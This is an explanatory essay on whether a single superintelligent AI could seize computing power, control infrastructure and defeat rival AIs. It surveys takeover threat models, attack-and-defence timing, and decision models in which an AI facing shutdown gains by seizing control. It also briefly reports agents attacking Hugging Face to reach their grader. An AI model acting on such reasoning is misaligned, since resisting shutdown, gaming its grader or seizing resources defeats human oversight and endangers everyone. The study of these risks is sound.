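# Whether one superintelligent AI could seize computing power, take over connected infrastructure and defeat rival AIs

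## The scenario and the steps it requires

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence, rather than any group of people, gains decisive power over the world. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the possibility for decades, and it now comes up in government debates and in AI companies' safety policies.

In one version of the scenario, a company builds an AI far more capable than any person, and it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It breaks into computers across the internet and runs copies of itself there. People notice and try to remove it, but they fail. The extra machines make it more capable, and it gains control of the power grids, communication networks and payment systems that everyone depends on. It also defeats the powerful AIs that other companies and governments have, and after that nobody can overrule it.

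### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and computer security. Writers set different thresholds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, records a use of the word for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a lower threshold for what he calls "powerful AI", a system that can do whatever a person can do through a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans. Much of the danger he describes comes from the number of copies that could run at once. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 to run millions of copies at superhuman speed.

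*Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, on which developers train and run AI. The *weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so an AI needs both to run somewhere new. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, and a *swarm* is many agents working together at the same time. In computer security, a *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help, and a *botnet* is a set of hijacked computers that obey one controller. The controller is usually a criminal, but in this scenario it is the AI.

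An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A *rival AI* is another AI of similar ability with different goals, whether or not humans control it. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then continues that research. In a *cascade*, the failure or seizure of one system causes systems that depend on it to fail or be seized in turn.

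A *decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead, in technology or anything else, that is large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines the term more strictly: the leader must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might build. A democratic world republic would qualify, so a singleton need not be an AI or a tyranny. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which is a much weaker claim than that a machine will do so by force. An outcome is *unipolar* if one AI holds the decisive power and *multipolar*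 if several do.

### Six steps

The story moves quickly from a break-in to world domination. It actually contains six separate achievements.

1. The AI gets compute that nobody gave it. The machines also have to be of some use, and an ordinary office computer is a poor substitute for a data centre full of AI chips.
2. It keeps that compute against attempts at removal. Owners can repair, disconnect or switch off their machines, and they have strong reasons to do so once they notice.
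3. It turns the compute into greater capability or greater numbers. More copies help only if they go on working towards the same end.
4. It controls infrastructure and does not merely disrupt it.
5. It overcomes rival AIs, including those that people set to defend their networks.
6. It makes its lead last. For Bostrom the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain.

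The fourth step is the easiest to overlook, because an AI could cut the power without controlling the grid. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose own goals don't conflict with those of the whole. They wrote the definition mainly with humans in mind, but it applies to any actor that sets goals. An AI that blacks out a region has intervened once. To control the grid by this standard, it would have to keep power flowing where it wanted despite storms, breakdowns and engineers' efforts to take the system back. The requirement about parts also applies to the third step, since an AI spread over a million copies would have to keep their goals from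 conflicting.

Since the scenario needs every step, it cannot be more likely than the least likely step. If each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance given success in those before it, the chance of completing all six would be about 26 percent. Such calculations can easily mislead, because the estimate for the sixth step has to account for the strength an AI has shown by completing the first five. A real takeover might also skip a step. A developer could willingly supply enough compute to make theft unnecessary, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a deliberate human decision to release highly agentic systems as one route to loss of control.

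### Whether the AI would try

All six steps concern ability. They matter only if the AI makes the attempt, and Amodei's own statement of the danger carries that condition. His "country" of AI copies would have a good chance of taking over the world, in the words Fortune quotes, "if for some reason it chose to do so". (It might also do so on behalf of a person who ordered it to, but then the power would belong to that person for as long as the AI obeyed.)

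The usual reason to expect an attempt is that power helps with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom split the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily be benevolent. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi can calculate more of them if it survives, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. This may also apply to modest goals. An AI asked for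 exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

The main objection is that AIs would not necessarily seek power just because it is useful. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The takeover argument must show that AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, not only that they would seek some. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain simplified environments, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open, and so favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this result is not enough to support the takeover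 argument, because counting possible values does not show which ones training will produce.

He is right that the argument needs a premise about training, but his evidence that training goes well is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer fast, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. A good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But those agents were trying to get at the system that graded their work, which is a far narrower aim than taking over the world.

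Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches an intermediate conclusion. He models an agent whose final goals are unknown to an observer, and asks when the observer can still predict that it will choose the more powerful position. Sometimes this is possible, but the options often can't be ranked by power. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one quarter, leaving each of the others at one twelfth. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would choose the first option, while an agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second.

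This difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every agent in the model, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The prediction is therefore strongest for an AI with a good chance of complete victory. In a world of many strong actors, where a grab for power is risky and rules out other things worth having, Tarsney thinks the argument may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do. Bostrom had already conceded that rival superintelligences complicate his thesis in ways not yet understood. An AI that expects to fail at the fifth step therefore has much less reason to begin the first.

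### Three claims that often run together

"AI could take over" may mean that an AI causes great damage online, that AIs as a group displace humans, or that one AI defeats all others. People shift between these meanings within a single argument, usually from the claim with the most evidence to the one with the least.

An AI could cause damage online with only the first two steps, and perhaps some of the third. Amodei warns of this kind of damage when he says that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet. The security experts in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) have doubts about his warning. Such an event could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and leave nobody in control. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

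AIs can displace people without breaking into any systems. Amadori and colleagues describe several routes to human disempowerment, some through a sudden hostile takeover by one system and others through a gradual handover, as AIs replace people in economic, political and social roles. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the undermining of human control through over-reliance on AI "passive loss of control". Takahashi sketches an "ecosystem" of interdependent AI agents that people could not shut down, just as they could not shut down the internet today. None of these forms of displacement requires one AI to defeat another. The AIs might trade and cooperate while people stop taking part in decisions.

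Only the claim that one AI defeats all others requires every step on the list. A very costly outbreak of AI agents would be strong evidence of danger online, but it would not show whether the same agents could run a power grid or beat the AIs that defenders sent after them. Similarly, evidence that strong AIs hold one another in check would count against a single victor but would do little to reassure people, because a stable balance among AIs might take no account of what people want.

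### What can count as evidence

No superintelligence has been observed, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds apply to different steps. Worms and botnets have long seized computers and resisted removal, but they could not plan. Blackouts and other infrastructure failures show how far a disruption can spread, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could take control. Experiments can test an AI's abilities one at a time under known conditions. The incidents of 2026 show what AI agents did on real systems without instructions, though the facts are less clear than in an experiment. The evidence on whether an AI could defeat its rivals and keep its lead permanently is mainly theoretical argument, written scenarios and expert judgement, all of which depend heavily on their assumptions.

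The Singapore Consensus says the present evidence is about component capabilities, not current systems' ability to cause a full loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of that kind, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk uncertain. Such judgements go out of date quickly. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A failed attempt by last year's model is therefore poor evidence of what next year's model can do, though a demonstrated success does establish a minimum for later models.

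## Arguments that one AI would pull ahead and win

The best-known argument that a single AI would defeat all the others is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom reasons that if the *takeoff* from roughly human ability to superintelligence is fast, one project will probably complete it before the next one begins. The resulting AI can use its lead to disable the competing projects, and with no competitors left it can keep control permanently.

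### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff is possible because an AI improves at a speed equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. As long as people supply the effort, the AI improves slowly. Once the AI supplies most of it, every improvement adds to the effort available for the next one, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. Bostrom thinks this takeoff could last only days or even hours, though he also discusses takeoffs that last years or decades.

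Whether one project finishes its takeoff before any other begins depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. In past technology races, the gap was between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, which launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union. With gaps like these, a takeoff of a few weeks would have one winner, while a takeoff of ten years would have several projects under way at once. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also give a commercial reason to expect several powerful AIs after a slow takeoff. They think the first developer would probably license out copies, and competitors would have time to catch up with alternatives.

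The leader must also be willing to use its lead. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom attributes such restraint partly to "confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems" (quoted in Wu's 2022 student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*), and thinks these would restrain an AI less. Wu argues that the American lead was also too small to dominate anyone. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then it did not give the United States control. A rival can use such delays to develop a defence, which usually takes less time than achieving domination.

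Bostrom's claim that the lead would be permanent has a similar weakness, because the leader can disable only the projects it knows about, and Wu points out that some may develop in secret. Bostrom is right, though, that an AI made up of copies with a single goal would leak fewer secrets than a company whose employees can quit. Wu goes further and says betrayal would never happen, but that is true only if the copies keep the same goal.

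### The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Bostrom's argument grew out of a debate in late 2008 between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. They debated whether an intelligence explosion would be local, that is, whether it would happen inside one project and leave the rest of the world behind.

Yudkowsky argued that one AI would pull ahead of its rivals. Humans had improved their tools and knowledge but never the design of the brain that produced them. An AI could rewrite the part of itself that makes improvements, and he expected its progress to accelerate suddenly once it passed a sharp threshold. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away as long as each fission set off slightly less than one more on average, but it doubled every two minutes once that number rose slightly above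 one. He also expected separately built AIs to differ so much internally that they could not easily exchange parts, so one project's discoveries would not easily spread to others.

Hanson accepted that the world economy might come to double in weeks, since growth had already sped up greatly with farming and again with industry. But he expected much of the world to share in that growth, because innovations spread as competitors copy products, hire away staff and buy what they cannot make. He thought that most progress consists of many small improvements and that no single team makes more than a small part of them. A small project working alone would therefore have to outgrow the rest of the world with almost none of the discoveries made elsewhere.

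The disagreement is therefore more about how much of a project's progress comes from its own work than about speed. Recent history partly supports Hanson's view. OpenAI released the first prominent "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, including its weights, in January 2025. But human researchers developed that technique, and OpenAI used it in a public product. Discoveries that an AI made itself and kept secret would be harder to copy.

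### What a lead is worth

Whether a leading AI would pull further ahead depends heavily on how capability grows, as some simple mathematics shows. Suppose that a single number, x, measured an AI's capability, although no such measure exists and benchmark scores are only a rough substitute. Suppose also that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader after a fixed delay, and that nothing passes between them.

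If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader is 2^(lead/doubling time) times as capable as its rival. With a doubling time of nine months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead makes it 8 times as capable. In both cases the ratio stays constant while this growth continues.

If growth feeds on itself more strongly, so that dx/dt = x², a leader that starts at 1 follows x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A rival 0.1 time units behind follows x = 1/(1.1 − t). The ratio of the leader's level to the rival's is (1.1 − t)/(1 − t), which rises slowly at first and then grows without limit as t approaches 1.

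| Growth | Lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every nine months | three months | 1.26 times throughout |
| Doubling every month | three months | 8 times throughout |
| dx/dt = x² | 0.1 | 1.2 times at t = 0.5; 2 times at t = 0.9; 11 times at t = 0.99 |
| dx/dt = √x, starting from zero | 0.1 | 1.23 times at t = 1; 1.02 times at t = 10 |

With steady doubling, the leader's advantage depends on how short the doubling time is. The blogger Beren writes in a January 2026 essay that to become a singleton, an AI needs its capability to double in much less time than separates it from its nearest competitor. In the x² case, the advantage is large because the formula assumes that each gain makes the next one proportionally faster, all the way to t = 1. Real growth cannot reach infinity, so the formula must fail somewhere before then, and the advantage at that point could be 2 or 11.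 With diminishing returns, as in the last row, the same delay gradually stops mattering.

The result also changes if the other assumptions are relaxed. If the leader's capability doubles every six months and its rival's every nine, the leader's advantage doubles every eighteen months, even though neither AI's growth rate is increasing. If the rival can copy the leader's discoveries, the gap narrows. These calculations don't show how large an advantage the leader would need to win. An AI 1.26 times as capable as its rival probably could not defeat it, but nobody knows how much an eightfold advantage would help in a conflict.

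### Whether a slow takeoff could also have one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could still gain a decisive advantage if the takeoff lasted years. He was responding to the view that Bostrom's argument seems to lose its force in a takeoff that slow, because many projects would grow side by side, trade and theft would spread their innovations, and coalitions would form against any front-runner.

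He restated his argument more carefully in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. A 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but it plausibly was during and after the Industrial Revolution. He infers that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If a slow AI takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common today. A company would have to keep its AI discoveries secret for only a few years, or even months, whereas industrial secrets had decades to leak out of entire economies.

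In the same review, Kokotajlo retracts the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 ideas a year. The company is a year ahead. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rivals need only about five weeks to find 100 ideas, so the company must hoard 1,000 to stay a year ahead. It could do so if all its progress came from its own secret discoveries, but if 90 percent comes from public ones, everyone speeds up together and its lead in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the 20th century.

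This correction supports Hanson, but it does not settle the matter. A commenter asked whether the power to win might depend on the number of secret ideas and not on the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and conceded that his model was crude. He also still thinks that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if about 30 percent of strategically relevant research took place inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom defenders of the shared-growth view often cite, agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not expect it of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight a government, since it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism. (He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company.)

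### Cortés and Pizarro as precedents

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a conqueror can win without having more power than the rest of the world combined, which some critics of the takeover scenario assume is necessary. The paper cites three small expeditions that overcame much larger opponents. Kokotajlo reports that by the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, 16 cannons and 13 boats, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's few hundred men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while the emperor's army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby.

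Factors other than weapons also helped decide these campaigns. Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at that final assault, many from peoples who already wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and subjugated them too. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the conquistadors' boldness, firepower and horses, and divisions within both empires, among the factors that historians emphasise. Smallpox also killed many people on all sides in Mexico.

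Critics of the analogy argued that disease was decisive and that an AI could not count on similar luck. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in the success of Afonso de Albuquerque, who built up Portuguese power around the Indian Ocean. But Afonso mostly took trading ports and did not conquer large states, which weakens the example. Kokotajlo accepted that a conqueror may need some disarray to exploit, but he thinks this is common.

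The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. The Aztecs had no guns, no horses and no previous knowledge of the invaders, a far greater disadvantage than being a few months behind another AI company. The conquests do show that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, if it finds allies and its opponents fail to unite. An AI's victory would then depend on its own abilities and on which side other AIs and people took.

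### Whether small differences compound

Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a person's intelligence is tied to one brain, whereas an AI can make perfect copies of itself at no cost and run them on all the hardware available to it. They argue that even if several highly capable AIs appeared at the same time, small differences between them would therefore probably compound, through more compute and recursive self-improvement, until one might dominate the rest.

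They state this claim in a short passage and do not model a contest between AIs. Their formal model concerns how much risk society should accept in exchange for growth. By the mathematics above, a lead compounds only if the AIs grow at different rates or if growth feeds on itself strongly. Copying alone is not enough, because the rival can copy itself too. Hardware growth at their baseline rate is not enough either. They expect general computing power to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, so a three-month lead would give an AI only 5 to 7 percent more of it, though they note that compute for training the most advanced models has grown much faster. The claim therefore depends on self-improvement, which for several reasons might be slower than the argument needs or more available to rivals.

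Compute limits how fast an AI could pull ahead, because researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, ten times as much research labour yields only about 3.5 times as much progress unless the compute for experiments also grows. New chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive. Training a new model takes three to six months, by Beren's estimate, so an AI with a three-month lead might finish one more generation than its rival, or none. But a shortage of compute holds everyone back, and it may protect the position of whoever already has the most chips.

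Improvement may also get harder. Beren thinks the available evidence points to diminishing returns, with developers having to keep doubling training resources to get equal steps of improvement. Wu expects that a leader may run into such limits first, which would let the others catch up. That would slow the takeoff and make a lead less valuable, but it would not rule out a winner. If progress levelled off only at a very high point, the first AI to reach it might have enough time to act. Beren also notes that a future AI might learn new skills while running, as people do, without waiting for anyone to train a successor.

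Stealing the leader's weights would help a rival much more than the slow spread of ideas. Growiec and Prettner's premise that copies are perfect and free applies to stolen copies too, so a thief with enough chips would match the leader at once, at least until the leader produced its next model. If the developer discovered that the AI was misaligned and kept it under guard, the precautions would make it harder for the AI to escape and for rivals to steal it. An AI that had already escaped would be running on other people's machines, and would have to hide its weights there from all its competitors.

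### The evidence of 2026

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assume that AI will eventually do the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this has gone at one company. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

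The published part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

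How close a doubling of speed is to an intelligence explosion depends on how much more productive researchers must have become to achieve it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. More training compute also improves models, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends about equally on labour and on compute for experiments, so labour must rise by the square of that, four to nine times. Cotra settles on a slightly higher figure because new ideas also get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own productivity gain at about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

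Tadepalli thinks this overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. When he includes this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, not in the compute used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the loop still depends partly on buying chips, and an AI that had to seize its compute might not keep the same pace.

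Other measurements also suggest that AI helps researchers substantially but does not work alone. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers were at least twice as productive, though not eight times, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate from September. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training, but saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. So the feedback that Yudkowsky predicted has begun, with people still involved, but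 a single estimate of a doubling is not enough to tell whether growth will follow the x² curve.

The chance of a single winner depends more on whether rivals also speed up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and then doubles its pace. If its rival stays at the old pace, the leader will be ahead by fifteen months of old-pace progress after a year. If the rival makes the same jump three months later, it stays three months behind, but that gap now equals six months of old-pace progress. If both speed up on the same day because they buy the same tools, the rival's lag shrinks to six weeks. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate can't be used to distinguish these cases.

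Business figures suggest that the order among developers can change. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, from a smaller base. Revenue pays for compute, so a difference in growth rates could compound. But here it has helped a smaller company catch up with a larger one, and an early leader in AI would also risk being caught. Todd also describes fierce price competition from openly available models, which suggests they are not hopelessly far behind.

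Revenue is only an indirect sign of progress, and released models are not much better, because companies use stronger ones internally. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Anthropic also removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic is therefore trying to keep at least its research methods to itself, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. Outsiders also learn about progress late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold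 for automated research.

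## Arguments that rivals would resist, bargain or combine

The case for a single winner mostly concerns how fast the leading AI improves and how far ahead it is. But its rivals would respond in the meantime. They could prepare defences, offer the leader a deal or join forces, and governments could sabotage the leading project before its AI could win.

### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that one AI ends up dominant, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. They call this the *polarity problem*. In their simplest model, the leader attacks as soon as it can and one rival tries to protect itself. The outcome depends on how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, how long the rival needs to set up a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. One AI wins if

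attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. A rival that lags by a week is ready on day 17 and survives, but one that lags by 30 days isn't ready until day 40 and loses.

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the takeoff because both AIs need the same time for it. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up widens the gap between projects. The difference arises because the model assumes that an attack always succeeds if it comes before the defence and always fails if it comes after, however strong the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the odds of victory depended on each side's resources. Odds that depend on resources seem more realistic, so the formula is better for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a winner.

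Their illustrations show how much the probability of a single winner depends on the inputs, and nobody knows which inputs are closer to the truth. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take only days, might reasonably put the probability at 92 percent or more. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, it falls to about 0.3 percent.

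Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean provisionally towards numbers that favour the attacker, partly because attackers in computer security seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a rival's software has 100 flaws, the attacker needs only one that is still open, and each side has found one at random. The chance that the defender has repaired the attacker's flaw is only 1 in 100. Even if each side has found 99, the attacker still gets in 99 times out of 100, because it has probably found the one flaw that the defender missed. The defender is certain to be safe only when it has found all 100. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that greater investment may eventually favour the defender, but in this example it does so very late. Real systems usually have several layers of protection, which helps the defender sooner. The lag between rivals is harder to guess. It would be long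 if AI abilities grew in unpredictable jumps, and short if many companies were working at the same level.

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values complete victory at 1, coexistence with its rival at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of victory is above 60 percent. If a failed attack left it no worse off than coexistence, any chance of victory would justify attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than coexistence, and a failed attack to be only somewhat worse than coexistence. They therefore expect the leader to attack unless failure brings a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

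Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's later models add two complications that favour defence. The first is that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to consider that a stronger rival might strike while it is still preparing its own attack. The second is that an AI with many rivals has to beat all of them. If it has a 90 percent chance against each of ten rivals and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all ten is only 35 percent. The outcomes may not be independent, since rivals that share software may share weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think one winner is likely if there are two AIs with a long lag between them, and less likely if there are many AIs that are unsure of their rank. They put no overall probability on a single winner. The current situation is closer to the second case, because several companies have strong models and keep their best ones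 partly hidden. But an AI good enough to attack its rivals might also be good enough to find out how far along they are.

### Why an AI might attack too early

An AI may attack even with poor odds of winning if waiting would be worse. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward *r* at every step until people switch it off. It can instead seize control, which means a one-time loss of reward but lets it keep earning *r* forever. The AI values a reward 1 percent less for each step it has to wait. If the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* minus the one-time loss. The AI should therefore seize control unless it would lose more than about 49*r* by doing so.

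This result assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, even a free attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 51 percent. But if the developer is about to replace the AI, so that the risk of shutdown is 50 percent per step, cooperating is worth only about 2*r*, and the AI should make a free attempt at any chance of success above 2 percent. The model also assumes that the AI has no objection to seizing power, so Thorstad's criticism applies here too. Saklakov finds that an AI has no incentive to seize power if its values count heavily against doing so.

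The arrival of rivals creates similar pressure. Developers often release new versions, and each may have slightly different goals, so an AI may regard even its own successor as a rival. A simple model from online discussions of AI risk describes the choice between attacking and waiting. Let *P* be an AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at a given time, and let *N* be the number of comparable AIs, including itself, that would then fight for control. If each is equally likely to win that fight, the AI's overall chance is *P*/*N*. Waiting raises both *P* and *N*, so it could improve or reduce the AI's overall chance.

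Suppose *P* starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half. After six years the AI's overall chance, *P*/*N*, has risen from 1 percent to 5.6 percent, so it should wait. If the growth rates are swapped, its chance falls to 0.2 percent, so it should attack at once. The starting odds don't affect that choice. An AI that improves slowly would therefore be the most reckless, because it would gain the least from waiting. People would see a series of failed attacks long before a serious one. They might also get help from other AIs, which would want to stop whichever one was closest to winning.

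This prediction holds only for AIs that care about a single goal, expect their successors to have different goals, and judge their own odds correctly. An AI whose successor would want much the same things has little reason to hurry. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead expects AIs to behave like a population before a revolution, mostly avoiding isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to act together. He thinks there would be scattered incidents, but that they wouldn't make the world stop using AI. On his view, people could infer very little about their safety from a quiet period.

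Even if many weak attempts came first, the chance that one of them would succeed could be high. If 100 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent. If each attempt had a 0.01 percent chance, it would be about 1 percent. A series of failures is therefore reassuring if the attempts were hopeless and people tightened security after each one, but not if the attempts were merely unlucky.

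Dividing by *N* lowers each AI's chance of winning, but the model still assumes that one AI wins the fight that follows. If impatient AIs attacked early and lost, those that waited would fight among themselves, and the winner might not be the first or fastest-improving AI. If the others kept combining against whichever AI was ahead, there might be no winner for a long time.

### Bargaining and broken promises

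Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this idea, which comes from the political scientist James Fearon, to conflict between AIs and people. Much of the argument also applies to conflict among AIs.

Suppose two rival AIs, A and B, both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. The expected value of fighting is then 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

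Now suppose they both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. Fighting will then be worth 0.8 to A, so B can expect at most 0.2. B prefers to fight now, which is worth 0.3 to it. A would like to promise B 0.3 next year as well, since keeping 0.7 is better for A than fighting now for 0.5. But once A is stronger, it will gain by breaking the promise, and B knows this. Unless A can bind itself to keep the promise, they fight, even though neither has made a mistake.

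A could try paying B in advance. Suppose the prize is an income of 1 a year, and fighting now would give B an expected 0.3 a year. A could offer B the whole income this year and 0.2 a year after that. B should accept if the income will last only a few years, but it does better by fighting if more than seven years follow the first. A struggle for permanent control of the world involves far more than seven years, so advance payment would probably not be enough to prevent a fight.

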